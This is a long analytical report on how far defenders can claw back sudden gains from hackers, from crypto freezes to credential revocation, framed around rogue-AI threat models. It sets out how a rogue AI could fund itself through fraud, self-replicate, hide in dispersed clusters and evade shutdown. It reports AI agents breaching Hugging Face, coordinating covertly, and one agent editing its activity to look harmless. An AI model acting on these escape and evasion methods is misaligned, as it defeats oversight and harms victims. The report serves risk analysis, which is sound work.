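# How much of a sudden gain attackers keep after defenders revoke, freeze, patch and seize

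## What a sudden gain is and the four ways to take it back

A sudden gain, or jump, is the resources an attacker acquires in a single compromise of someone else's computer systems. The attacker may be a person, a criminal group, a government or an AI system. Gradual growth is earning, investing or stealing in small amounts, so that resources rise by some percentage each month. Defenders usually try to reverse a jump once they notice it. A clawback is any action that takes the gain from the attacker or makes it unusable, and the retained share is the fraction the attacker can still use afterwards.

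In an invented example, a group starts with $1 million and grows by 5 percent a month. It has about $1.8 million after a year and needs 49 months to reach $11 million. If it steals $10 million on the first night, it has $11 million by morning. If defenders take back $9 million of that within the week, the retained share is 10 percent and the group holds $2 million. The theft then puts it about 14 months ahead of ordinary growth, instead of 49.

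One view is that attackers keep most sudden gains, because they need only minutes to take something and then copy, convert or spend it, while defenders may need days or weeks to respond. The other is that defenders can reverse most of these gains, because stolen money and access are worth little unless exchanges, token issuers and system owners keep accepting them, and those parties together have far more resources than the attacker.

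The disagreement bears on rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside its developer's or operator's control. Such a system would probably start much weaker than the people and well-behaved AI systems opposing it. A large break-in is one way to close the gap, especially in simple growth models that treat the jump as permanent. AI agents can already carry out such break-ins. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got into part of the production systems of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described the incident as a sign that models are getting better at long, multistep cyber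 operations, particularly without the safeguards meant to restrict them. The case is good evidence that AI agents can make such gains, but much weaker evidence that they can keep them, because Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion.

### Four kinds of gain

Money is the simplest kind of sudden gain because a dollar or a crypto token has one holder at a time, so the thief no longer has whatever the victim gets back. Defenders can take money back through recovery, which returns the asset to its owner, or through a freeze, which stops the asset from moving and leaves ownership to be decided later.

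Access is the passwords, keys and accounts that let their holder into a system. An intruder normally has a copy of these, so defenders have to take access away by making every system stop accepting the copy. This is difficult because access to one system tends to lead to access to others. The agent at Hugging Face, for example, harvested credentials for the company's cloud services and computing clusters, then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

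An attacker gains computing power by hijacking machines or by running up usage on someone else's account. The hardware stays where it was, and its owner can wipe it or switch it off if they know which machines the attacker controls. This doesn't undo work the machines have already done, so an attacker who used them for a week to crack passwords still has those passwords.

Defenders cannot recall copied information. The victim still has the original, so getting a copy back achieves nothing. The thief can easily make more copies, and the victim cannot check that the last one has been deleted. A stolen password becomes useless once the account has a new one, which is why this report groups credentials with access. Owners have no similar way to make a stolen customer list, product design or set of AI model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) useless. The Hugging Face agent reached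 several credentials, which the company could cancel, and a limited set of internal datasets, for which it had no equivalent remedy.

### Why anyone can trace stolen crypto and often nobody can stop it

Much of the evidence on taking back stolen money comes from cryptocurrency, where transfers are public. They are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, usually with no company or government in charge. According to *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), the network groups transactions into blocks, and entries last because each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old entry would change the fingerprint of its block and of every later block, and the other computers would detect and reject the change.

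Funds on the ledger sit at an address, which works roughly like an account number. To move them, the holder signs a transaction with a private key, a secret number mathematically linked to that address. A wallet is the software or device that stores such keys. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid, but they cannot check whether the signer is the rightful owner. A thief with the key therefore has full control of the funds, and Yaga and colleagues note that the victim generally cannot undo the transfer.

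The same design makes stolen money easy to follow. Anyone can see every transfer, but people can create as many addresses as they like without identifying themselves, so the ledger shows where the money is but not who has it. After hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, an analyst publicly tracked $242 million of it through two days of laundering, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). The tracking did not stop the money from moving. No company issues bitcoin or ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, so there is no issuer that can freeze them. The lawyer Patrick Tan, quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes*, saw two ways to stop such coins: the thief sends them to an exchange or broker that is able and willing to freeze them, or the police obtain the private keys. An exchange in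 that position is a chokepoint, a party that can block a gain and that the gain must pass through to be useful.

Stablecoins are the main exception. A stablecoin is a crypto token tied to a currency, most often the US dollar. Most have an issuer, a company that creates the tokens in return for ordinary money and redeems them later; Tether issues USDT and Circle issues USDC. The token runs on a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, and the issuer can write powers for itself into that program. According to *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, an issuer can put an address on a deny-list, after which the contract rejects its transfers, and can withdraw tokens by destroying them and issuing replacements. It can do so without knowing who controls the address. FATF gives DAI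 as an example of a stablecoin without these powers.

A few blockchains can also freeze funds directly. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 networks, which found that 16 had active fund-freezing functions and another 19 could add them with fairly minor changes. Whether anyone can stop a stolen token therefore depends on the token and its network.

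### Four responses

Defenders revoke a credential by declaring a key, token, certificate or permission invalid, so that systems stop accepting it. They don't have to find the intruder or the stolen copy, which makes revocation one of the few responses that victims can carry out alone. It covers only the credentials that defenders know or suspect the intruder has. Hugging Face first cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

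Defenders have to trace stolen money through the public record before anyone can freeze the addresses that hold it. *StableAML* (2026), a study of money laundering through stablecoins, cites evidence that issuers have frozen over $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC. A freeze catches only what is still at the address. Of 1,990 frozen USDT addresses examined in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), 146, or about 7 percent, held nothing, and another 250 held less than $1,000. Not all of the missing money escaped, because issuers sometimes destroy tokens after freezing them, but the number of frozen addresses is still a poor measure of how much money was frozen.

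A patch fixes the flaw that let the attacker in. It closes that route to everyone, but it does not recover what was taken or, by itself, remove an intruder who is already inside. Removing every foothold is a separate job called eviction. The agent at Hugging Face entered through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. The company fixed both weaknesses, and it separately removed the agent from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines.

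A takedown targets the servers, internet domains and hosting accounts an attacker depends on. In November 2026 the US Justice Department said the government had disrupted the cloud infrastructure behind FaceStealer, a scheme in which North Korean hackers used fake video calls to trick people into installing malicious software. The scheme had brought in around $400 million over 18 months, according to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*. Losing the servers makes the next theft harder but doesn't recover what was already stolen. Attackers can also plan for a takedown. The Hugging Face agent sent instructions to its hijacked machines through public online services, and this control system could move itself from one place to another.

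### Counting what the attacker keeps

Reports of thefts often don't distinguish between freezing stolen money and getting it back. An early example is Bloomberg News' *Binance Recovers Stolen, Disguised Crypto Loot From Mega Hack*, from April 2022. Hackers had stolen more than $600 million from Ronin, a service that players of an online game used to move crypto. They sent some of it through a mixer, which hides the link between sender and receiver. Binance still found $5.8 million in 86 accounts on its own exchange. The headline uses the word "recovers", but the company's spokesperson described a freeze, which covered less than 1 percent of the theft.

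Six categories keep these things apart.

| Category | Meaning | Can the attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | Everything that left the victim's control | The starting total |
| Frozen | An issuer, exchange or court has blocked it, and the owner does not have it back | No, while the freeze holds |
| Recovered | The owner has it back | No |
| Still held but traceable | The attacker controls it, and defenders know where it is | In part: it can move, but many businesses will refuse it |
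| Laundered | The attacker has hidden its link to the theft or turned it into money that others accept | Yes |
| Spent | The attacker has exchanged it for goods or services | The attacker has already had the benefit |

Every stolen dollar is in one of the last five rows at any given time, except for what the attacker has lost while moving the money. In the two days of laundering that The Block described, the attacker lost about $22 million of the $242 million to fees, poor exchange rates and price moves.

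In a slower response to the same invented $10 million gain, defenders freeze $3.5 million and recover $0.5 million. The group still holds $3.5 million that investigators can see, has laundered $2 million, has spent $0.3 million and has lost $0.2 million in fees. The retained share is 58 percent if the visible money counts as the group's own, and 23 percent if that money is treated as stuck. The lower figure has some support, since Bernardo Brites, who runs a stablecoin company, told CNA that marked funds "usually sit there for years". But an attacker who can wait years still has the money, so it is often more honest to report a range than a single number.

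The categories fit money best. For access and computing power, successful revocation and eviction have the same effect as recovery. Copied information stays in the first row permanently, though it may go out of date.

A freeze stops the attacker from using the money but does not return it to the victim. Former US prosecutor Ari Redbord described the remaining steps in CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*. The issuer moves the tokens to a wallet that the thieves cannot reach, a seizure warrant sends them to a government account, and the government must then show a court in a civil forfeiture case that the funds were connected with the crime. Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* reports that of more than $2.7 billion frozen after the Binance theft, about $27.8 million had been returned by early December 2026. Frozen money that has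 not been returned is still a loss to the victim, but the freeze is what matters when judging how strong the attacker has become, as long as it holds.

Reimbursing customers does not lower the attackers' retained share. Binance set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds and reserves to cover the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. That protects its customers but takes nothing from the thieves. The same is true of insurance payments, so every customer can be repaid in full while the retained share is still 100 percent.

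## The case that sudden gains last

AI safety researchers studying rogue AI have developed the most detailed version of this view. They ask whether such a system could get enough money and hardware to keep itself running, and whether anyone could then stop it. Most of this work is about gradual growth, but a sudden gain strengthens the argument because one large theft could immediately pay for hardware that the system would otherwise need months or years to afford.

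An early version of this argument came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2023 it proposed studying whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the proposal listed freelance work and cybercrime as ways for an agent to make money. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes developed the idea for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024).

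### METR's threat model of 2024

The model starts with an AI system leaving its developer's control. The developer might publish the weights, a thief might steal them, or the system might copy itself to outside computers.

The loose copies then need money, which they can earn or steal. The paper uses business email fraud to estimate how much a rogue population could bring in. Here, a scammer poses as a supplier or executive and persuades an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. This suits AI agents because it is mostly writing convincing messages, and many copies can do it at the same time.

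The agents spend the money on computing power. They could have people buy chips for them at retail, or set up shell companies that look like ordinary AI startups. Each new machine runs more copies, and those copies bring in more money.

To avoid shutdown, the agents spread their hardware over many small, hidden clusters. Running a model takes much less power than training one, so a cluster could sit in an ordinary office building. According to the paper, it would be impractical for authorities to find and close them all.

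They disagreed about how far this could go, particularly whether rogue agents would reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used in AI data centers. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. At that rate, 10,000 would cost roughly $220 million to $350 million a year. A group living on fraud would need a large, steady income to pay for them. A thief who took $6.3 billion in one night, as in the Binance theft, and kept all of it could pay the higher figure for about 18 years.

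In 2024 this argument concerned systems that did not yet exist. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, have since tested the copying step by instructing models to break into a server and install a working AI model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse, against 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both installed a different, openly available model because they had no access to their own weights. In another test, the open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the initial prompt.

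These were easy targets. Each had one deliberate flaw and none of the monitoring companies normally use, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly also expected that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would give the agent away. The experiments did not test whether agents can make money or hide from people looking for them, and the 2024 argument depends on both.

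### What METR has said since

METR's later assessments of actual systems have been fairly reassuring, though each covers only a short period. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still treated rogue replication as one of two main precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover. But it thought agents developed over the following six months were very unlikely to manage such replication. They would have to acquire and defend resources while police and fraud teams searched for them, and METR expected this to require much more reliability than agents had.

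METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's researchers, who believed agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

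Both of those judgments concern a company searching its own computers, which is much easier than finding hidden clusters around the world because the company can inspect its machines and switch them off. The report is therefore good evidence that agents in early 2026 would have struggled to avoid being found and shut down inside a lab, but weaker evidence on the 2024 claim about hidden hardware.

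Wijk, who co-wrote the 2024 argument, later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents coordinating the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. The agents showed some of the teamwork that rogue replication would require.

AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

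### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) turns the argument into a dated story that branches off from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. In the story, developers build the first AI that can replicate without human control in early 2026. About six months later, someone openly releases a model capable enough to do this. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue instances are running. Roughly 70 percent exist to make money, 20 percent work on cyberwarfare for states, and 3 percent have destructive goals.

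In this story, enforcement slows the growth of the rogue AI population but doesn't reverse it. Governments set up teams to track rogue AIs, leading AI companies help, and many instances lose their machines. But eliminating all of them would mean shutting down most data centers, which would be too damaging for any government to accept. The authorities go after the most harmful instances first, so the quieter ones that make money keep multiplying. Even the destructive group is never eliminated, partly because other rogue AIs keep turning destructive. New laws require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people. The population still reaches about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

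In one episode of the story, a cloud provider notices that a powerful AI is renting its machines. Reporting this would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or a rogue employee, copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can get this stronger model, and it replaces most of the existing rogue population.

The first part of the forecast was nearly right. Palisade's experiments, published in May 2026, showed openly released models copying themselves from machine to machine, at least against weak targets. But the predicted wave had not followed by the autumn. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape was still hypothetical.

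The incidents that did occur were smaller. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that all those known by then had happened during tests of hacking ability, and that only the Hugging Face attack involved a breakout. In several others, an outside testing company had given the models internet access by mistake. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone raised the alarm, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. This is a small example of the evasion the 2024 argument assumes, although the agent was still running on its testers' systems.

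Ånestrand's forecast was at the least too early. It described 100,000 rogue AI instances that supported themselves largely through crime, were public knowledge and caused a brief panic. A hidden population could exist unreported, but one like that would be hard to miss. Ånestrand also seems to have been wrong that a capable open model would quickly lead to a wave of rogue AIs. One reason may be that they have few places to spread. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers that have suitable chips and are both reachable and vulnerable. The failed forecast is little evidence about whether enforcement could shrink a rogue population, because the predicted population did not appear.

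### Four premises

The same reasoning applies to human thieves and hackers. It rests on four premises: attackers choose the moment, gains disperse before anyone reacts, anyone can copy information, and a small remnant is enough to regrow from.

An attacker can spend months opening accounts, writing laundering software and renting servers before the defenders know they need to act, then carry out the theft when the victim is least ready. Transformer reports that the unwanted behavior in every one of the summer's incidents took at least several days to detect, and in some cases weeks or months. People had set up these tests themselves, so a victim with no warning might do worse. Attackers often have an even bigger advantage in fiction about rogue AI. In two of the four stories that Ånestrand compares in *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, the AI escapes without anyone noticing.

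The head start matters because attackers use it to spread the gain out. A thief can split money across thousands of addresses and convert it into other currencies, and an intruder can use one password to collect several more. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At that pace, an agent could replicate at least 240 times in a row in 10 days, if it never ran out of suitable machines. Defenders then need many parties to act, and nobody may be able to direct them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once self-copying agents are running across many organizations' systems, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

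Defenders may also keep finding new parts of an operation after they think they have contained it. In September 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites. The agents had used such sites as hidden message boards. The report is evidence that agents leave traces in many places, but it does not describe them installing copies of themselves on these sites.

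Copying makes dispersal much harder to reverse because every copy of a file is complete, whereas a thief who disperses money has to divide it. In Palisade's tests, each new copy had the full weights and could run without contacting the machine it came from, so switching off the original would not have stopped it. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that soon no one would be able to switch off a rogue AI, Futurism reported in May 2026. He imagined a system that had copied itself to thousands of computers, far more than the three hops in Palisade's test.

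According to the regrowth argument, an incomplete clawback only buys time. Suppose defenders shut down 99 of every 100 copies of a rogue AI, and the survivors double every week. The population is back to its old size in less than seven weeks. Leaving only 1 copy in 1,000 would delay its recovery by a little over three more weeks. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) states that a self-copying population can survive only if each member produces more than one successor on average. Money works in a similar way. In the invented example of a $10 million theft, the group lost $9 million to defenders and still had twice what it started with.

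This argument assumes that the survivors can grow as they did before. If the first wave spread through a flaw that defenders have since fixed, or paid for machines through accounts that are now closed, the survivors may stop growing or die out. Supporters reply that the survivors are likely to be those that depended least on those flaws and accounts.

They also compare rogue AI with insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often outlasted very expensive efforts to eliminate them. Such groups divide into cells that know little about one another, so losing one does not expose the rest. Rogue agents could likewise form dozens or hundreds of cells that each work out their own security. The agents would have to make the cells differ on purpose, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and a method that finds one could find them all.

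The comparison with insurgencies supports the fairly modest claim that rogue AIs would be hard to eliminate. An insurgency can survive for decades without winning, and rogue AIs could likewise survive without controlling even 5 percent of the world's AI chips. Their position could also worsen over time if the makers of newer and better chips took more care over who received them. The stronger claim, that sudden gains help attackers overtake defenders, is true only if what the attackers keep grows faster than the defenders can remove it.

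The later sections test the premises as follows.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Attackers choose the moment | How fast the response must be |
| Gains disperse before anyone reacts | Which stolen money can be frozen, as the Binance theft of October 2026 shows; Whether an emergency patch undoes a break-in; Who must cooperate, who refuses and what freezing costs |
| Anyone can copy information | Whether revoking keys ends an intruder's access; What defenders can take back and what they cannot |
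| A small remnant is enough to regrow | Whether seized servers and networks stay down; Whether what attackers keep can outgrow the defenders |

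## The case that defenders can reverse them

The opposing view focuses on what happens when attackers try to use what they stole. Exchanges, companies that trace stolen crypto, and some AI safety researchers have each argued for a different part of it. They say that other people can refuse to honor what a thief holds, that defenders now detect and undo attacks much faster, and that some attackers give the money back. The most general argument is that a majority with most of the world's resources can match anything a small minority does.

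### A thief still needs someone to trade with

Much of what attackers take is a claim that some company has to honor. A bank balance is the bank's promise to pay, a USDT token is Tether's, and a cloud account is useful because it gives access to the provider's machines. The companies behind these claims are mostly on the defenders' side, and so are most of the firms that sell chips and computing time. If these companies refuse to deal with the attackers, the claims are worth nothing to them.

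Bitcoin has no issuer, so a thief needs only one willing buyer to turn it into dollars or hardware. If most of the market refuses stolen bitcoin, it becomes slower and more expensive to spend, but not worthless.

Limited laundering capacity is a bigger problem for someone with a sudden gain than for someone who steals a little at a time. Suppose a launderer can quietly handle $1 million a week. That is plenty for a small fraudster, but a thief with $1 billion would need 19 years.

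North Korean hackers seem to face a limit of this kind. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain tracing, said in a December 2025 report republished by Asia Times that slightly over 60 percent of the value they launder moves in transfers below $500,000, while other thieves mostly use transfers of $1 million or more. Moving the $1.5 billion that hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 in transfers below $500,000 would take more than 3,000 of them. The North Koreans rely heavily on Chinese-language laundering networks and typically take about 45 days to launder the money, which Chainalysis attributes to their limited access to the financial system.

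The same report is also evidence that enough people still deal with them. North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, a record, and 45 days is a short delay for that much money.

### The Venus attack of September 2025

On faster responses, Chainalysis says in the same report that the ability to detect, respond to and even reverse attacks is "a fundamental shift" from the early years of decentralized finance (DeFi), when a successful hack often meant a permanent loss. DeFi services are programs on a blockchain that do the work of a bank or exchange. The report's example is Venus Protocol, a DeFi lender that held about $2.7 billion in deposits, according to DL News' *Venus Protocol votes to liquidate attacker who stole $13m from victim*.

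On September 2, 2025, attackers used a compromised version of the video-call program Zoom to trick a Venus customer into giving them control of a $13 million account. A month earlier, Venus had started using Hexagate, a monitoring service that Chainalysis sells. Hexagate flagged suspicious activity 18 hours before the theft and again as it happened. Venus paused its lending program within 20 minutes, so the attackers could not move the assets out.

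Venus could then take the stolen assets back because they were still inside its own system. The attacker had used them as collateral, according to Rekt's *Phished Founder, Liquidated Thief*. A lender normally seizes collateral when it no longer covers the loan. Here Venus switched on an emergency power to seize the attacker's collateral, used it in a single transaction and switched it off again. All five wallets that voted on the plan had approved it.

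Chainalysis says the seizure came within seven hours and service resumed within 12, but Rekt puts the seizure at about 12 hours after the theft. Venus later returned positions worth $11.4 million to the victim, according to The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim* (2025). Chainalysis also says a vote froze $3 million that the attacker still controlled, leaving the attacker with a loss.

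Defenders took everything back from the Venus attacker in half a day, but the 18-hour warning had not prevented the theft. The recovery depended on the attacker leaving the money in a program that its operators could pause and change. If the attacker had moved it elsewhere in the first 20 minutes, the vote would probably have recovered much less.

Venus did worse in March 2026. According to Rekt's *Venus Protocol*, an attacker had spent nine months buying up a little-traded token called THE, and Venus allegedly did nothing after community members flagged the attacker's address as suspicious. The attacker then got around a limit on deposits, put up 3.67 times the permitted amount of THE as collateral and borrowed about $14.9 million against it. Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026) puts the lender's unpaid debt at about $2 million. BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident*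 (2026) found that the attacker lost money too. The technique was a version of the "donation attack" that had cost Venus almost $1 million in March 2025, so neither that loss nor the warning had led to a sufficient fix.

The wider figures for 2025 are mixed. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* reports that victims' average response time fell by roughly half in the second half of the year. But total crypto theft barely changed, at $3.41 billion against $3.38 billion in 2024, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Losses in DeFi stayed low even as deposits recovered. Chainalysis suggests that DeFi security has improved or that thieves have moved on to exchanges and personal wallets. Either would mean fewer successful attacks on DeFi, but not necessarily more reversals of those that succeed.

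### Who publishes the recovery figures

Many of the figures on recovery come from companies that sell tracing or monitoring, or that run exchanges. These companies often have the best data, but they also benefit if people believe their methods work.

Two such companies claim credit in the Venus case. Chainalysis credits its own product, Hexagate. Hypernative (2025), a competitor, says its chief technology officer contacted Venus in less than two minutes and that this warning allowed Venus to pause. Venus may well have received both alerts. Hypernative's account ends by inviting readers to request a product demonstration. All of this makes it hard to tell how much the paid monitoring contributed, though it doesn't cast doubt on the recovery itself.

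The research arm of the crypto exchange Binance estimated that authorities and companies seized or froze about 11 percent of illicit crypto transaction volume in 2025, according to Digital Today. Binance said this was about 55 times the rate for traditional financial assets, which implies a traditional rate of about 0.2 percent.

Digital Today reports a dispute over how Binance calculates its statistics and what they cover, but the objections it quotes concern an earlier set of numbers. In November 2025 Binance claimed its direct exposure to illicit funds had fallen by 96 percent since early 2023. Chainalysis replied that Binance's figures left out some kinds of crime, including hacks and ransomware. TRM Labs, another tracing company, said the statistics Binance attributed to it covered only certain categories. Binance acknowledged that its analysis was incomplete. These objections are a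 reason to be careful with Binance's numbers in general, but they don't show the 11 percent is wrong.

The 11 percent figure also has problems as a measure of clawback. It combines frozen and seized money and covers many kinds of illicit transactions, so even if accurate, it may be very weak evidence of what happens after one large theft. Taken at face value, it means criminals kept the use of the other 89 percent.

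### Why the Liquid attackers returned most of the bitcoin

In September 2026 attackers took about $319 million in bitcoin from the Liquid Network and returned 85 percent of it the next day. Liquid is a sidechain, a separate blockchain tied to Bitcoin, which the company Blockstream built for faster and more private transfers. Users lock bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive the same amount of a token called L-BTC. When they hand the L-BTC back, the network releases the bitcoin if at least 11 of its 15 signing machines approve.

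Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so it needs another way to stop people from creating money. In an example from *liquid hack* (Narula, 2026), someone with 10 coins splits them into one output of 4,010 and another of minus 4,000. The total is still 10, but the person can abandon the negative output and spend the other. Liquid therefore requires a range proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a hidden amount is not negative. Checking these proofs is slow, so the software records which ones have passed. A bug in this record-keeping let the attackers pass off a bad output as one the software had already checked.

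The attackers rehearsed by planting 68 copies of the same proof on the network over 14 hours and making three small withdrawals to test the route, according to Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*. On September 6 they created about 4,000 L-BTC from nothing and exchanged it for real bitcoin. This took 36 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026), and emptied roughly 95 percent of the reserve.

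The money passed through SideSwap, a company with permission to withdraw bitcoin from Liquid for customers. SideSwap was on the defenders' side and could have refused, but a chokepoint only works if someone there notices a problem, and SideSwap forwarded nearly the whole reserve to a stranger. Narula reports that SideSwap later acknowledged it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

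Four hours after the payout, the attackers wrote in a Bitcoin transaction, "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". White-hat hackers look for security flaws to get them fixed, and some move funds out of a vulnerable system intending to return them, often for a fee. Within 12 hours of the theft, the attackers had asked where to send "most" of the bitcoin. They then told Blockstream to fix the bug first, because the network was still at risk. Blockstream replied the next morning that it had patched the machines connecting Liquid to Bitcoin. That afternoon the attackers returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept 598.5, worth about $47 million.

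They said they waited because anyone else who found the flaw could have drained the returned money. Their reason for returning it at all is less clear. Real white hats would want to give it back, but they would not normally take almost everything before reporting the flaw, or keep 15 percent without an agreement. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the crypto security company Ledger, said this did not look like usual white-hat practice, though criminals do not usually contact their victims either. He suggested that they might be well-meaning people who had experimented heavily with AI language models and did not know how to report a flaw.

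Or they may not have known how to launder so much money. The same question came up in 2021, after a hacker took about $600 million from Poly Network, a service for moving crypto between blockchains. Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* describes experts debating whether the hacker was a white hat or had found the money too difficult to launder. The hacker returned nearly all of it and said they would not claim the $500,000 reward, according to Fortune's *crypto platform offers 500000 bug bounty to hacker for returning stolen assets* (2021).

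The timing at Liquid fits a voluntary return better than a forced one. The attackers made contact before Blockstream had publicly threatened them, and strangers soon offered to help them, including a currency-swapping site that advertised itself for laundering. But Blockstream had sent the attackers one encrypted message half an hour before they offered to return the money. Its contents are not public, so it could have included a threat or a promise.

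Pressure did not recover the rest. The attackers demanded a 10 percent bounty from Blockstream's own money. Blockstream refused, called it theft and said it would work with police and exchanges to trace the coins, according to The Block's *'Return the bitcoin'* (2026). The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) reported that Liquid's reserve was full again by November 3, but only because Blockstream had put in about 600 bitcoin of its own. The attackers still had 15 percent of what they had taken.

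The Liquid case is weak evidence that defenders can reverse a theft, because the attackers chose to return most of the money. A government that steals to pay for weapons, or a rogue AI that steals to buy computing power, would have much less reason to do so.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most general argument comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether people would keep most of their influence over the future if a few AI systems had goals that conflicted with theirs.

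The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it. For example, suppose the second player in tic-tac-toe had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

Christiano applies a similar idea to resources. Suppose unaligned AI, with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99 percent. Christiano divides this majority into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, each should end up with about as much as the unaligned AI, and the majority keeps 99 percent. This assumes that a group with similar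 resources can always find an equivalent to whatever the unaligned AI does.

Christiano gives several ways this could fail. People may be unable to build aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI. Their values may change over time, or an AI may manipulate them. Many people care mainly about the near future and may spend resources that an AI would invest. Humans are physically fragile, so a violent conflict could hurt them more than it hurts an AI. An AI that cares less about destruction can also take greater risks or make more credible threats. In the discussion that followed, Christiano added that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

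Theft fits the assumption awkwardly, though Christiano doesn't list it as a separate exception. If 100 equal groups each rob another group at random once a year and take the same amount, every group gains as much as it loses on average, so nobody's share changes. But if the unaligned AI is the only one that steals and the other 99 groups obey the law, it gains that amount every year and loses nothing.

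The majority can counter theft without stealing, by lawfully clawing back what was taken. If the unaligned AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and steals another 1 percent, it doubles its share. If defenders then take back nine-tenths of what it stole, it has 1.1 percent. The less it keeps of what it stole, the closer the outcome is to the one Christiano's assumption predicts.

The defending majority can also match the attacker's skill by using equally capable AI to find and fix its own flaws first. This becomes difficult if the attacker's methods are too complicated for people to understand, because defenders would have to let their AI systems respond without checking each step.

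Clawback also requires more cooperation than Christiano's argument, in which each of the 99 groups only has to compete as well as the unaligned AI. To make stolen money unusable, nearly all of the groups have to refuse it, including any that could profit by accepting it when others won't.

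## Which stolen money can be frozen, as the Binance theft of October 2026 shows

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement. The theft is a useful natural experiment in clawing back stolen money, because the thieves took many different assets from one victim in one night, and companies had the power to freeze only some of them.

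Stablecoins made up 54 percent of the loss, according to figures from the blockchain tracing company Elliptic reported by Voice of America. Issuers froze roughly three-quarters of the stablecoins. Defenders stopped only about 5 percent of the other stolen assets.

### From the first transfer to the first freeze

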